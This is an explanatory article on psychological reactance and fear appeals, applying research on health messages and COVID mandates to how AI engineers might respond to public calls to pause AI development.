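# Psychological reactance to calls to pause or stop AI development

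## What is psychological reactance, and how could a call to pause AI provoke it?

Psychological reactance is the motivation to restore a freedom a person feels is threatened or lost. The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. It offers an explanation for why people resist advice, orders and bans they might otherwise have accepted, and why they occasionally do exactly what they have just been told not to do. Much of the later research concerns health messages, because campaigns about drinking or smoking tell people how to live and sometimes have the opposite of the intended effect.

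A pause call is a public demand that AI developers halt or slow some or all development, for a time or indefinitely. Several open letters since 2023 have included one. The audience includes AI builders, meaning the researchers, engineers and executives who develop the systems, and a pause would require them to give up something they now do freely. If Brehm was right about people in general, some builders may oppose a pause more firmly after hearing the demand than they would have otherwise. No published study seems to have measured this among AI builders, so applying the theory to them means inferring from studies of other groups, such as students and members of online survey panels.

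### Brehm's four steps

In Brehm's theory of reactance, a freedom is a belief about how one may act. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) explains that people have a freedom if they know an option exists and think they are able to take it. Freedoms can involve attitudes and emotions as well as actions. People who don't hold such a belief can't experience reactance, so someone who has never imagined training a large AI model loses no freedom in this sense when told that nobody should.

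The next component is a threat to the freedom, which is anything that makes it harder to exercise. *Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter by Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), distinguishes threats from eliminations. An outright ban eliminates a freedom, while social pressure only threatens it. Even a favor can be a threat if the recipient feels obliged to return it. By this distinction, a nonbinding call to pause AI is a threat, while a law that stopped all large training runs would be an elimination.

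The perceived threat arouses reactance, which drives the last step, restoration. People can restore a freedom directly by doing what the message discourages or refusing what it recommends. When American states raised the drinking age from 18 to 21, underage college students drank more, according to a 1989 study that Rosenberg and colleagues cite. Restoration can also be indirect. A person may attack the source of the message, deny that the threat exists, watch or encourage others who defy it, use a related freedom, or come to like the forbidden option more. Residents of Dade County, Florida, showed this last response after the county banned phosphate detergents in 1972. Some smuggled them in from neighbouring counties. *Counterfinality*, a paper on why obstacles can make an option look more useful, describes a study in which people in Miami rated phosphate detergents as better at cleaning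 clothes than people in Tampa did, where no ban applied. The study compared two cities rather than randomly assigned groups, so other differences between the cities could have contributed.

### What raises reactance

Brehm expected reactance to grow with the importance of the freedom and the size of the threat. Experiments support the prediction about threat size fairly well. Rosenberg and colleagues report that more severe threats produce stronger reactance, and that people resist more when they can see that someone intends to persuade them. Brehm also predicted that reactance rises with the share of a person's freedoms under threat, but the evidence for this is thinner. One early experiment supported it, but a later one did not, and few researchers have returned to the question.

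A threat to one freedom can also grow when it implies threats to others. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, tested this with 90 female students at Duke University. Each student expected to write short essays on five issues, and believed a partner in another room would choose which side both of them took. The experimenters wrote the partner's notes, and every note assigned the side the student already favoured. Students in the control group got a polite note that stated a preference and added "if it's all right with you". The others got a note that began "I've decided we will both agree" (or disagree). Half of this second group expected no further notes, and half expected the partner to choose the side for the remaining four essays too.

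The students then marked their own opinion again on a 31-point scale. Those with the polite note had moved 1.37 points further towards the side they already favoured. Those with a single blunt note had moved 0.27 points away from it, a change too small to separate reliably from the control group's. Those who expected four more such decisions had moved 4.17 points away from the opinion they had been ordered to defend. They rated the partner about as likeable and competent as the other groups did, which makes dislike of the partner a weak explanation. However, the groups held only 30 students each, and the critical measure covered a single issue (federal aid to church-run schools). An earlier experiment by the same two researchers had also found no effect of expecting further notes, which they attributed to a weak manipulation.

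If the result carries over to pause calls, a demand to halt one training run should provoke more reactance when builders expect limits on publishing or hiring to follow. A builder who already leans towards a pause could also lean away from it if told to support one. Nobody has tested either prediction on AI builders.

Reactance may also depend on timing. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, discuss findings that reactance is stronger just before a restriction begins than after it has taken effect. They interpret these findings using a theory from Brehm's later work, in which effort is lowest when a goal is very easy or plainly impossible, and highest in between. A call for a pause comes before any restriction, when resistance can still change the result. On this account, a ban that nobody could evade might provoke less reactance than the campaign for it.

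### How researchers measure it

Brehm thought that researchers could not measure reactance directly and could only predict its effects. This left the theory open to misuse. Reynolds-Tylus notes that it became too common to blame reactance whenever an appeal failed.

Dillard and Shen (2005) compared four models of reactance: counterarguing alone, anger alone, both with separate effects, or both so intertwined that they act as one. The intertwined model fitted best in two experiments, one urging people to floss and one urging students to drink less. The combined score for anger and negative thoughts also accounted for the whole effect of the perceived freedom threat on attitudes and intentions. A 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 participants supported the same model.

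In the original procedure participants rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them, from 0 to 4, and then write down whatever they were thinking as they read it. Coders remove the emotions and the irrelevant thoughts and count the negative ones. Many later studies replace the written thoughts with ready-made statements. Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, asked 4,013 adults in the United Kingdom to rate statements such as these from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

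| What the statement measures | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Freedom threat | "The message tried to make a decision for me." |
| Anger | "This message makes me feel irritated." |
| Negative thoughts | "The thoughts I had while watching this video were mostly unfavorable." |
| Trait reactance | "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me." |

The last row concerns personality. State reactance is a response to a particular message at a particular moment, while trait reactance is a lasting tendency to see threats to one's freedom and push back against them. In one study that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, a message presenting COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory raised state reactance more than one presenting it as voluntary, but only among people high in trait reactance. Critics of the trait scales, including Brehm, suspect that the scales explain little and may mostly measure negative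 emotion. A few questionnaire scores would therefore not be enough to support a claim that AI builders are "reactant people".

In the sugar trial, participants watched an animated film about cutting down on sugar, a film about sunscreen or a film about earthquakes. Average reactance was 1.99 for the sugar film and 1.56 for the earthquake film. Both averages are on the "disagree" side of the scale, so the typical viewer of the sugar film denied being angry. Viewers also agreed with its advice, with average agreement above 4.1 out of 5. A message can therefore provoke some measurable reactance and still be broadly accepted.

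Studies in this literature often report the standardised difference d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. Dividing by the spread makes studies with different scales comparable. In the sugar trial, the gap was 0.43 points and the spread was about 0.79, so d was roughly 0.55 and the two audiences' scores still overlapped heavily.

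The correlation r measures how closely two measures rise and fall together, from −1 (a perfect inverse linear relation) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a perfect direct linear relation). If engineers who felt more pressured by a message tended to be angrier about it, with many exceptions, r might be 0.4.

The intertwined measure has a weakness that matters a good deal for AI, which is that anger and negative thoughts have many causes, including bad grammar. Kim, Levine and Allen (2017) found that poor arguments and personal insults produced the same intertwined pattern as threats to freedom. Researchers therefore recommend also measuring the perceived threat to freedom and checking that it leads to the anger and negative thoughts. *Pushing Reactance Theory* reports an online experiment with 955 participants in which this two-step sequence fitted the data better than its logical alternatives.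 Almost all of this work concerns persuasive messages, and *Applying reactance theory to study consumer responses to COVID restrictions* leaves open whether the model fits actual restrictions equally well. The model is therefore better supported for pause calls, which are messages, than for a pause imposed by law.

### An engineer reads "All labs must stop now"

Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, trains language models at a frontier company, one of the firms that build the most capable AI systems. One morning she reads a post that says "All labs must stop now."

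Ruth believes that she is free to choose what she works on and that her team is free to start its next training run in a month. If a researcher had interviewed her the week before, she would have described these as real and important choices. She could easily lack this sense of freedom. If the company had already cancelled the run, or if she thought managers made all such decisions without her, the post would threaten little that she regarded as hers.

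The threat then comes from the wording. "Must" is an example of what researchers call controlling language, which denies choice. Experimenters often contrast it with words like "perhaps" and "maybe". "All" and "now" leave no room for exceptions or delay. Ruth would agree with the statement that the message tried to make a decision for her. If she disagreed, it would be hard to call what she felt next reactance.

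Reactance itself would show in her ratings of irritation and anger, and in the thoughts she wrote down, such as "Who are they to tell us?" or "They have never trained a model." A researcher would want both because the measure combines them.

Ruth might try to restore her freedom directly by volunteering for the next training run. She might instead respond to the post by writing that its writers know nothing about machine learning, decide that the danger is imaginary, applaud a friend at another company who has publicly refused to stop, or find her project more exciting than she did the day before. She might also show no visible reaction. A researcher could attribute any of this to the post only by comparing her with similar engineers who had read a milder version or none at all.

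### Disagreement, failure to persuade and boomerang

If Ruth rejects the call, at least three things could have happened, and public argument about pause calls tends to treat them as the same.

She may simply disagree. Perhaps she already thought last month that a pause would let less careful developers catch up, and would think so however politely someone made the request. The standard measure handles this case badly, because a coder will count the objection she lists as a negative thought, just as if she had invented it on the spot to defend herself.

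The message may also have failed to persuade her, leaving her opinion unchanged. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) distinguishes such a lack of change from motivated resistance, in which a person actively tries not to change. An appeal can fail to persuade because it is badly designed or because other influences outweigh it. Motivated resistance need not come from a threat to freedom. It can also come from reluctance to change or fear of deception, according to the same paper. Ruth might like her job as it is, or suspect that the post comes from a competitor.

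A boomerang effect is a shift away from the position a message was meant to promote. Ruth's opposition, however loud, is a boomerang effect only if she is more opposed to a pause than she was before she saw the post, or more opposed than comparable engineers who never saw it.

Reactance can occur without a boomerang, and Sensenig and Brehm expected it to weaken a message's influence more often than reverse it. A boomerang can also occur without a freedom threat. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the personal insult produced the boomerang, while the freedom threat and the poor argument produced only resistance. A pause call that described builders as reckless or greedy could therefore backfire because of the insult alone.

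Rejecting a pause call is therefore not by itself evidence of reactance. A better test keeps the request the same and changes only how controlling it seems. Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues (2025), in *When Visual Communication Backfires*, did something close to this with environmental appeals in two experiments, of 240 and 259 participants. In the first, each pair of images carried identical text urging people to use public transport instead of cars. Across the two experiments, angry faces were associated with a stronger sense of threat, more reactance and less persuasion than happy ones. The face should have made no difference if people were weighing only the case for public transport. A similar test for AI would tell some engineers "All labs must stop now", present the same proposal to others as an invitation, and ask both groups about pressure, anger and support for a pause. A builder's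 public reply to an open letter provides none of those measurements. At most it shows something that looks like restoration, and someone who had calmly concluded that the letter was wrong could have written the same words.

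## How strong is reactance, and what makes it stronger or weaker?

Forceful wording provokes more reactance than polite wording, but it probably reduces support for a message only slightly. Resistance also seems to depend on whether people think they can still avoid a restriction, and perhaps on who is asking for it. Both matter for a call to pause AI development, which no law enforces.

### What the meta-analyses found

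Li and Shi's (2025) meta-analysis, *Message effects on psychological reactance*, pooled 146 effect sizes from 33 studies dated 2005 to 2024. Averaging the results of many studies makes one odd experiment less likely to mislead. Some of the effect sizes compare a forceful message with a mild one, some compare two ways of framing the same advice, and the rest relate people's anger or negative thoughts to how much the message persuaded them.

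| Relationship | Effect sizes pooled | Average r |
|---|---|---|
| Forceful rather than mild wording, and anger | 28 | .21 |
| Forceful rather than mild wording, and negative thoughts | 25 | .17 |
| Forceful rather than mild wording, and reactance overall | 53 | .20 |
| Gain rather than loss framing, and reactance overall | 12 | −.02 |
| Anger, and persuasion | 42 | −.23 |
| Negative thoughts, and persuasion | 39 | −.18 |

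The figure for overall reactance seems to combine the results for anger and negative thoughts (28 + 25 = 53), so it adds no separate evidence. An r of .20 corresponds to a d of about 0.41. At that size, a randomly chosen reader of the forceful version would show more reactance than a randomly chosen reader of the mild version about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference.

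Gain framing describes what people gain by following advice, and loss framing describes what they lose by ignoring it. The choice between them made practically no difference to reactance, although there are far fewer results on framing than on forceful wording. By analogy, "a pause would give researchers time to make AI safe" should irritate builders about as much as "without a pause, researchers will run out of time". The two could still differ in how many builders they persuade.

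Reactance may depend more on what a policy restricts than on how a message frames it. *Message framing to inform cancer prevention pricing interventions*, a 2019 experiment, tested messages about tobacco, alcohol and sugary products in the United Kingdom and the United States. Average reactance scores differed by product, at 2.72 for tobacco, 2.92 for alcohol and 3.14 for sugary food and drink, but framing had no overall effect. American participants were slightly more reactant than British ones.

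Li and Shi found that the effect of forceful wording varied with the medium and with how often people repeat the behaviour. Reactance was higher for text than for richer media such as video, and higher for habitual behaviours, according to *Ditch the directives*, a news release from their university, Hong Kong Baptist University. Pause calls usually reach builders as text, and many builders train models every working day. Both findings suggest that forceful wording might provoke more reactance in a pause call than it does on average, although neither comes from a study of people's jobs.

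The pooled figures show that angrier people are less persuaded. They don't support the claim in the same release that forceful language drives audiences to do the exact opposite of what the message requests, because everyone could have moved towards the message, with angrier people moving less.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reached broadly similar conclusions from 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. The results generally agreed with the theory but varied considerably between studies. The type of sample and the participants' age and gender accounted for some of the variation. The two meta-analyses draw on the same literature and probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

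Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that Ma and colleagues found a consistent but fairly weak link between reactance and persuasion. They also found weak evidence that reactance harmed persuasion more among men, which would matter for AI engineering, where most of the workforce is male. The number of threatening features in a message, such as commands and exclamation marks, did not predict how strongly people reacted. "All labs must stop now" may therefore be no worse than a sentence with "must" alone. These details deserve some caution because Petrova's article ends by citing a different paper's title and authors.

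Petrova writes that Ma and colleagues also left out studies of prosocial behaviour, such as organ donation, because people may have different motives for it. Pausing would require AI developers to give something up largely for the sake of other people, so it arguably belongs with the excluded behaviours.

### From reactance to lost support

Suppose that forceful wording affects persuasion only by provoking reactance. The correlation between wording and persuasion is then the product of the two links:

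.20 × −.23 = −.046, or about −.05

This is a d of roughly −0.09. On a seven-point scale of support for a pause, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a forceful call would leave average support about 0.14 points lower than a mild one. The figures for negative thoughts (.17 × −.18) give an even smaller correlation of −.03.

Multiplying the two averages assumes that reactance is the only route from wording to persuasion and that it causes the loss of support rather than just accompanying it. It also assumes that the relationships are roughly linear and that the two averages describe similar people and measures. The measures don't match perfectly, because the .20 combines anger with negative thoughts while the −.23 covers anger alone.

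The causal assumption is the most doubtful, because experimenters can randomly assign a message's wording but not the anger people feel. If Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, already opposed a pause, the post would both annoy her and fail to persuade her. Her answers would then strengthen the correlation even if her annoyance had no effect on her opinion, so the true effect would be closer to zero than −.05. Unreliable questionnaires usually have the opposite effect, because random errors in people's answers weaken the measured correlation.

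Wording may also affect support in ways that the multiplication does not include. Some readers may take "must" as a sign that the danger is serious, which would offset some of the support lost to anger. Others may think the writers are arrogant and trust them less.

Even so, it limits how large the effect could be. If the link between reactance and persuasion were twice as strong, d would still be only about −0.18. If reactance determined persuasion completely, with a correlation of −1, the product would be −.20 and d about −0.41. Under these assumptions, harsh wording alone could not turn an audience of supporters into opponents.

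This limit has two exceptions. The .20 compares two ways of making the same request, so it leaves out any reactance that the request provokes even when it is made politely. Builders may feel that a courteous proposal to stop their work threatens their freedom almost as much as a rude one does. The average can also conceal large changes in a few people. A d of −0.09 could mean that everyone moves slightly, or that one reader in twenty moves by nearly two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) and the rest don't move. The difference hardly matters in a general health campaign, but it could matter a great deal for AI, because a small number of executives decide whether the largest training runs go ahead.

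*Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) describes an experiment with 190 people in the United States who had not completed a course of COVID-19 vaccination. They read a post that appeared to come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The forceful version said "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!", and the mild version asked people to "please choose" to get one.

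The forceful version raised the perceived threat to freedom by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Each additional point of threat was associated with 0.47 units more reactance, and each unit of reactance with an attitude to vaccination that was 0.54 points less favourable. Multiplying the three figures gives an attitude 0.24 points less favourable, or about 0.17 standard deviations. This is nearly twice the estimate from the pooled figures, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.48 points, so the result is compatible with the smaller estimate. It also depends on the same causal assumption, which may not hold because people who already distrusted the vaccine had a reason both to resent the post and to rate vaccination badly.

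Effects this small are hard to detect. By the standard formula, an experiment needs roughly 1,900 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.09. The studies Ma and colleagues pooled averaged about 300 participants. A researcher who showed two versions of a pause call to a few hundred AI engineers and found no difference in support could conclude only that any difference was not large.

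### The global COVID-19 experiment

One experiment did have enough participants. *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) reports data from 25,718 people in 89 countries, collected between April and September 2020. Participants read a short supportive message about keeping their distance from others, a short controlling one, or no message. The supportive message promoted choice. Such messages acknowledge that a request is difficult, explain the reason for it and leave people some say in how to respond. The controlling message was forceful and shaming.

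Before collecting data, the researchers decided to ignore effects they could not clearly distinguish from a d of 0.05 or less, because with so many participants even a trivial difference could pass a conventional significance test.

Defiance, meaning the desire to do the opposite of what the recommendations asked, averaged 2.54 among people who read the supportive message and 2.79 among those who read the controlling one, a difference equivalent to a correlation of about .06. People who read no message also averaged 2.79, so the supportive message reduced defiance slightly and the controlling message had no measurable effect. This may be because the participants had already heard many messages about distancing. AI builders who have been reading pause calls since 2023 could be in a similar position.

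The researchers also measured controlled motivation, which means doing something to avoid shame or other people's disapproval. It averaged 4.68 after the controlling message and 4.34 with no message. The supportive message raised it nearly as much, to 4.58, so the controlling tone can't have caused most of the increase.

Neither message changed intentions by an amount the researchers considered meaningful. The average intention to keep a distance over the following week was 5.54 after the controlling message, 5.56 after the supportive one and 5.60 with no message. People who read the controlling message planned slightly more distancing over the following six months than those who read the supportive one, but this difference was also too small for the researchers to consider meaningful.

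These results give some idea of whether multiplying the links is reasonable. The controlling message raised defiance by .06 compared with the supportive one, and defiance correlated at −.28 with intentions for the next week. Multiplying the two predicts a difference of about −.02, and the observed difference was about −.01, with a confidence interval that reached −.02. The method was therefore roughly right for one-week intentions, where the difference was close to zero. For six-month intentions, it predicted a small loss that did not appear.

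People's existing reasons for distancing were much more strongly related to their defiance. Those who valued distancing for its own sake were much less defiant, with a correlation of −.52. This correlation compares people who already held different values, so it does not show that a campaign could produce the same difference by changing what people value. Still, it suggests that builders' existing views on the dangers of AI would predict their response to a pause call better than the call's tone would.

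The experiment is a limited guide to pause calls because most participants already agreed with the request to keep their distance. They were already doing so, intended to continue and felt little defiance, so there was little opposition for a change of tone to affect. Wording might matter more for a request that much of the audience rejects. The controlling message also combined commands with shame, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

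### Restrictions that may never happen

People often decide that losing a freedom is reasonable, although reactance theory predicts that they will resist the loss. Research on cognitive dissonance suggests that people come to like a decision more once someone has made it, and system-justification theory proposes that people want to see the social system they live in as legitimate.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that people rationalised a restriction that was certain to happen and resisted one that might not happen. This fits Schumpe and Leander's account of why effort fades when a goal is plainly impossible. A person who keeps objecting to an inevitable restriction has to live with resentment as well as the restriction.

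If this is right, builders would tend to resist a call for a pause, but would be more likely to look for reasons to accept a law with a fixed start date and credible enforcement. This depends on whether they expect to be bound by the law, and many laws leave that uncertain. Legislators can still amend a bill, a court can overturn a statute, and a company may be able to avoid a national rule by training its models abroad.

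A company's own decision to stop could therefore provoke less resistance among its staff than a request to stop made in an open letter, although no study has compared the two among AI builders.

Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, argue that reactance to policies such as car bans and vaccination mandates fades once the policies are in place. Their evidence comes from survey data on 49,674 people and six preregistered experiments with 4,629 participants, according to *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*, a seminar abstract on the work. In the experiments, as IFLScience describes them, half of the participants gave their views on a measure before it was introduced, while the other half learned that it was already in force. Resistance was stronger in the first group, whatever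 people thought about the issue.

The researchers' explanation is that before a change takes effect, people focus on what they will personally lose and think less about what society will gain. A builder facing a possible pause might think mainly about the cancelled project and the rival who could overtake it.

This resembles the finding by Laurin and colleagues, but it is not a replication, because timing and certainty are different. If a legislature passed a pause with six months' notice, the pause could be completely certain long before it took effect. Laurin and colleagues' result suggests that builders would start to accept the pause as soon as it was certain, while Granulo and colleagues' result suggests that they would continue to resist until it began.

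Opposition to an AI pause may not fade in the same way. Drivers may find life with a car ban easier than they expected, but a company that stops training may find the pause harder than it expected if its competitors continue and its customers leave. The British Psychological Society's *Unpopular policies get easier ride once passed* also notes that the study did not account for people's trust in government, which could affect how readily they accept a rule after it has passed.

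Smaller studies give mixed support. *Turning Restriction Into Change* describes an experiment with roughly 110 people that compared a voluntary proenvironmental initiative with two mandatory versions, one absolute and one relative. Average reactance was 2.13 for the voluntary version and 2.28 and 2.51 for the mandatory ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect. The experiment therefore offers no clear evidence that mandatory rules provoke reactance, or that the degree of compulsion matters.

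In *Don't touch that dial*, Heatherly, Baker and Canfield (2023) asked 500 Americans to imagine receiving a notice about a new temperature setting on a smart thermostat, worded with "might", "has", "will" or "must". They classed "has" as a mild threat, like "might", because people may not experience reactance over a freedom they have clearly already lost. More authoritative wording raised reactance, and so did a temperature two degrees below the lowest the person normally chose. The second result suggests that people object to the content of a change as well as its tone.

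Heatherly and colleagues also mention Brehm's argument that reactance is unlikely when people know that a loss of freedom is temporary and exceptional. If he is right, a six-month pause should provoke less reactance than an indefinite one, provided that builders believe it will end and not be repeatedly extended.

### What vaccine mandates add

Experiments on compulsory vaccination are more comparable to a legal pause than experiments on wording, because they vary the policy itself. Their results seem to conflict at first. Some researchers found that mandates provoke reactance, while others found that mandates make people more willing to comply.

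In *Vaccination policy reactance*, Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues compared reactions to mandatory and voluntary COVID-19 vaccination policies. Average reactance was 3.44 under the mandate and 2.54 under the voluntary policy, a difference (d of about 0.43) close to the average difference between forceful and mild wording. The mandate caused more reactance among people who already disliked mandates. Among people who supported mandates, the voluntary policy tended to raise reactance instead, so leaving everyone free to choose can evidently annoy people who think others should not have the choice.

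Reactance was also associated with other forms of opposition. In *Reactance revisited*, an experiment that compared unrestricted, scarce and mandatory vaccination, people with higher reactance had stronger intentions to engage in activism. For each extra point of reactance, these intentions were 0.67 points higher when vaccination was unrestricted and about 0.79 points higher when it was mandatory. Reactance was also more strongly associated with avoiding the vaccine under the mandate.

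Albarracin, Jung and colleagues ran a survey and three experiments in the United States for *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* (2021). In the survey, 86% of 299 respondents said they would get a COVID-19 vaccine if they needed it to work, travel or attend school, while 68% said they would want a free one that day. But the questions differ in timing as well as compulsion, so someone willing to be vaccinated the following month could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second.

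In the experiments, participants imagined that an employer either required vaccination against a new disease or preferred it but left the choice to them. They then rated how likely they were to get vaccinated, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Participants | Employer requires it | Employer leaves the choice to them | Reported d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359 online workers | 3.90 | 3.72 | 0.14 |
| 357 online workers | 3.96 | 3.85 | 0.17 |
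| 606 adults, nationally representative | 3.59 | 3.36 | 0.10 |

The requirement had a small positive effect each time. People high in trait reactance did not respond by refusing. In the second experiment, the researchers looked for a backlash among highly reactant people who had read that only 30% of their colleagues were vaccinated, because it seemed most likely in that group. Those participants also expressed stronger intentions under the requirement (3.60) than under free choice (3.38).

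The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Sprengholz and colleagues measured state reactance to a policy, whereas Albarracin and colleagues measured trait reactance and what people intended to do. An employee who resents a vaccination rule may still comply to keep the job. In the representative experiment, the requirement made people more willing to comply but did not significantly change their beliefs about the benefits of vaccination, its fairness, how common it was or their obligation to get vaccinated.

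This suggests that an enforceable pause law can change behaviour despite the reactance it provokes, because breaking it brings penalties. A pause call depends on persuasion alone, so if it provokes reactance, nothing makes up for the lost support. The comparison with employers is imperfect, though, because an employee has little power over a workplace rule, while a large AI company can lobby against a law, challenge it in court or look for a way around it. The link between reactance and activism may therefore matter more for AI than it did for vaccination.

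Compulsion may also affect behaviour that the rule doesn't cover. Albarracin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a computer game forced some players to vaccinate. Those players chose vaccination less often later in the game, when they were free to decide. An AI company could similarly obey a pause on training but do less voluntary safety work. This is speculation based on a game about vaccination, but if the effect occurred, someone who assessed a pause law only by compliance would miss it.

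### Who makes the demand

The psychologist Paul Silvia reported in 2005 that people resist a threatening message less when the communicator is similar to them. A demand may look more like advice, and less like an attempt to take control, when it comes from someone with similar interests rather than a stranger. If so, AI builders should resist a call to pause less when it comes from people who train models than from campaigners who never have.

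A person can be similar to Ruth in some ways but not in others. An engineer at a rival company shares her education, her daily work and probably much of her vocabulary, but works for a firm that would benefit if Ruth's team stopped and nobody else did. A retired researcher might have less in common with her but no competing product. We can't tell from Silvia's finding which kind of similarity would matter to Ruth.

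A large trial also casts doubt on whether changing the messenger will do much. Hachaturyan and colleagues tested three narrators for their film about sugar: a child, the child's mother and a family doctor. They expected adults to find the child least threatening, because a child has little social authority. Average reactance was 1.99 for the child, 2.03 for the mother and 1.95 for the doctor, with no reliable difference between them. Viewers did distinguish between the narrators in other ways, rating the doctor's expertise at 3.45 out of 5 and the child's at 2.99.

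This tests similarity only indirectly, since many viewers were not parents and the narrators differed mainly in authority. But it is evidence against the idea that a humble or unthreatening messenger can avoid reactance. If well-known AI researchers sign a call for a pause, people building AI might find it more credible but no less irritating.

The messenger should matter less once a pause becomes law. Few engineers are likely to think of legislators as people like themselves, but they would have to obey the law whoever wrote it, whereas a call to pause depends on their deciding to listen.

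## When do frightening warnings persuade, and when do they provoke denial?

Frightening warnings usually persuade people a little, at least about their health. They seem to work better when people believe the recommended action would reduce the danger. An AI engineer has reason to doubt that stopping work would do so, because her company's rivals may carry on.

Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a danger to persuade people to act against it. Many calls to pause AI are both fear appeals and demands. In "AI could kill everyone, so all labs must stop now," the warning could frighten a reader who is also annoyed by the demand.

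### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three ways people defend themselves against an alarming topic. As *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises them, people may stop paying attention, turn on the communicator and reject the arguments, or avoid the message by forgetting it, losing interest or playing down the danger. This work led to the curvilinear theory that moderate fear persuades better than mild or extreme fear.

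Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory (1975) focused more on people's judgments than on fear itself. According to Rogers, people judge how bad the danger is, how likely it is to affect them, and whether the recommended action would prevent or reduce it (response efficacy). A later version added whether they believe they can carry out the action (self-efficacy). A smoker may be sure that quitting would protect her lungs (high response efficacy) and equally sure that she would fail (low self-efficacy).

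In 1992 Kim Witte combined these ideas in the extended parallel process model. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat, Fear, Anger* credits her with bringing fear back into the theory. She also kept an older distinction between danger control, in which people act against the danger, and fear control, in which they only ease their fear.

*Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* applies the model to drivers. A driver who sees a warning first judges how serious a crash would be and how likely she is to have one. If the danger seems trivial or remote, she has little reason to think more about the message. If it seems serious, she considers whether putting her phone away would keep her safe and whether she could do it. If she believes both, she controls the danger by no longer texting at the wheel. If she doesn't, she controls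 her fear instead, perhaps by deciding that she can text and drive safely, which makes her feel better but leaves her in as much danger as before.

If Witte is right, a more alarming message can make matters worse when the audience thinks that nothing will help. Suppose that Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, reads that AI could kill everyone and that all labs must stop. Her response should depend on what she believes about the danger and the remedy:

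| | Ruth thinks stopping would work and that she can help bring it about | Ruth doubts that it would work, or that she can help bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the danger is serious | Danger control: she asks her managers to delay the next training run, or supports a pause in public | Fear control: she avoids the subject, dismisses the writers as doomsayers or decides that they exaggerate |
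| She thinks the danger is slight | She ignores the call, though she could act if she changed her mind | She ignores the call |

A builder who ignores a warning is not necessarily in denial. Ruth may have looked carefully at the evidence and concluded that the danger is small, and we can't use Witte's model to determine whether she is right.

Ruth could also accept that the danger is serious, conclude that stopping would achieve nothing, and say both openly. She would then be pessimistic about the remedy without denying the danger. As with reactance, a researcher could show fear control only by comparing Ruth with similar engineers who read something milder, and finding that her estimate of the danger fell or that she began to avoid the subject.

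Even if the warning frightens Ruth into acting, she may not do what it recommends. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* discusses the view of psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues that there is little good evidence for emotions directly causing behaviour. They think emotions mainly help people learn which actions to repeat or avoid. A frightened engineer might support a pause, but she might also move to safety research or decide that her own company should build the technology first. She would see each of these as a way to control the danger.

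### Why stopping alone may seem pointless

Health campaigners can usually offer a remedy that works for one person at a time. A tetanus vaccine, for example, protects whoever receives it, even if nobody else is vaccinated. But the benefit of an AI pause depends heavily on what other people do.

Suppose that five companies each have a 10% chance of building a catastrophically dangerous system next year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does so is

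1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If Ruth's company stops and the others continue, the chance is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Her company would have given up its main business to reduce the risk by about 7 percentage points. This would be a large benefit if the catastrophe were human extinction. But the benefit would disappear if the other four companies hired its engineers, took over its customers, and each became more likely to cause the catastrophe, with the chance rising from 10% to about 12.3%. If all five stopped, the risk from these companies would fall to zero.

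These numbers are invented, and the true effect could be larger or smaller. One company's pause would help more if it persuaded others to follow, and less if the companies used similar methods and were likely to make the same mistakes. If Ruth believes her company is the most careful of the five, she may even think a pause would increase the danger.

Ruth's own resignation would probably achieve even less, because the company could hire someone else. Her self-efficacy for resigning is high, since nobody can prevent it, but the response efficacy is close to zero. A binding pause on all five companies might well work, but her self-efficacy for that is low because she can't bring it about. An executive has more power because she can cancel a training run, but she also has to consider what rivals will do.

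"All labs must stop now" calls for collective action from readers who can mostly act only on their own. Witte's model suggests that builders who find the warning convincing would be at particular risk of fear control. Their doubt that acting alone would help (low response efficacy) could also be accurate, unlike that of a smoker who wrongly believes that quitting is useless. Reassuring them that one company's pause would be enough might therefore mislead them.

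### Where the meta-analyses disagree

Researchers have argued for decades about whether fear appeals work. In 2018 Kok and colleagues concluded that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published responses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American prevention group, considers them ineffective.

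A 2000 meta-analysis by Witte and Mike Allen found that information about efficacy made messages more persuasive. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used much stricter criteria. It included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured actual behaviour, and six qualified. In those six, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

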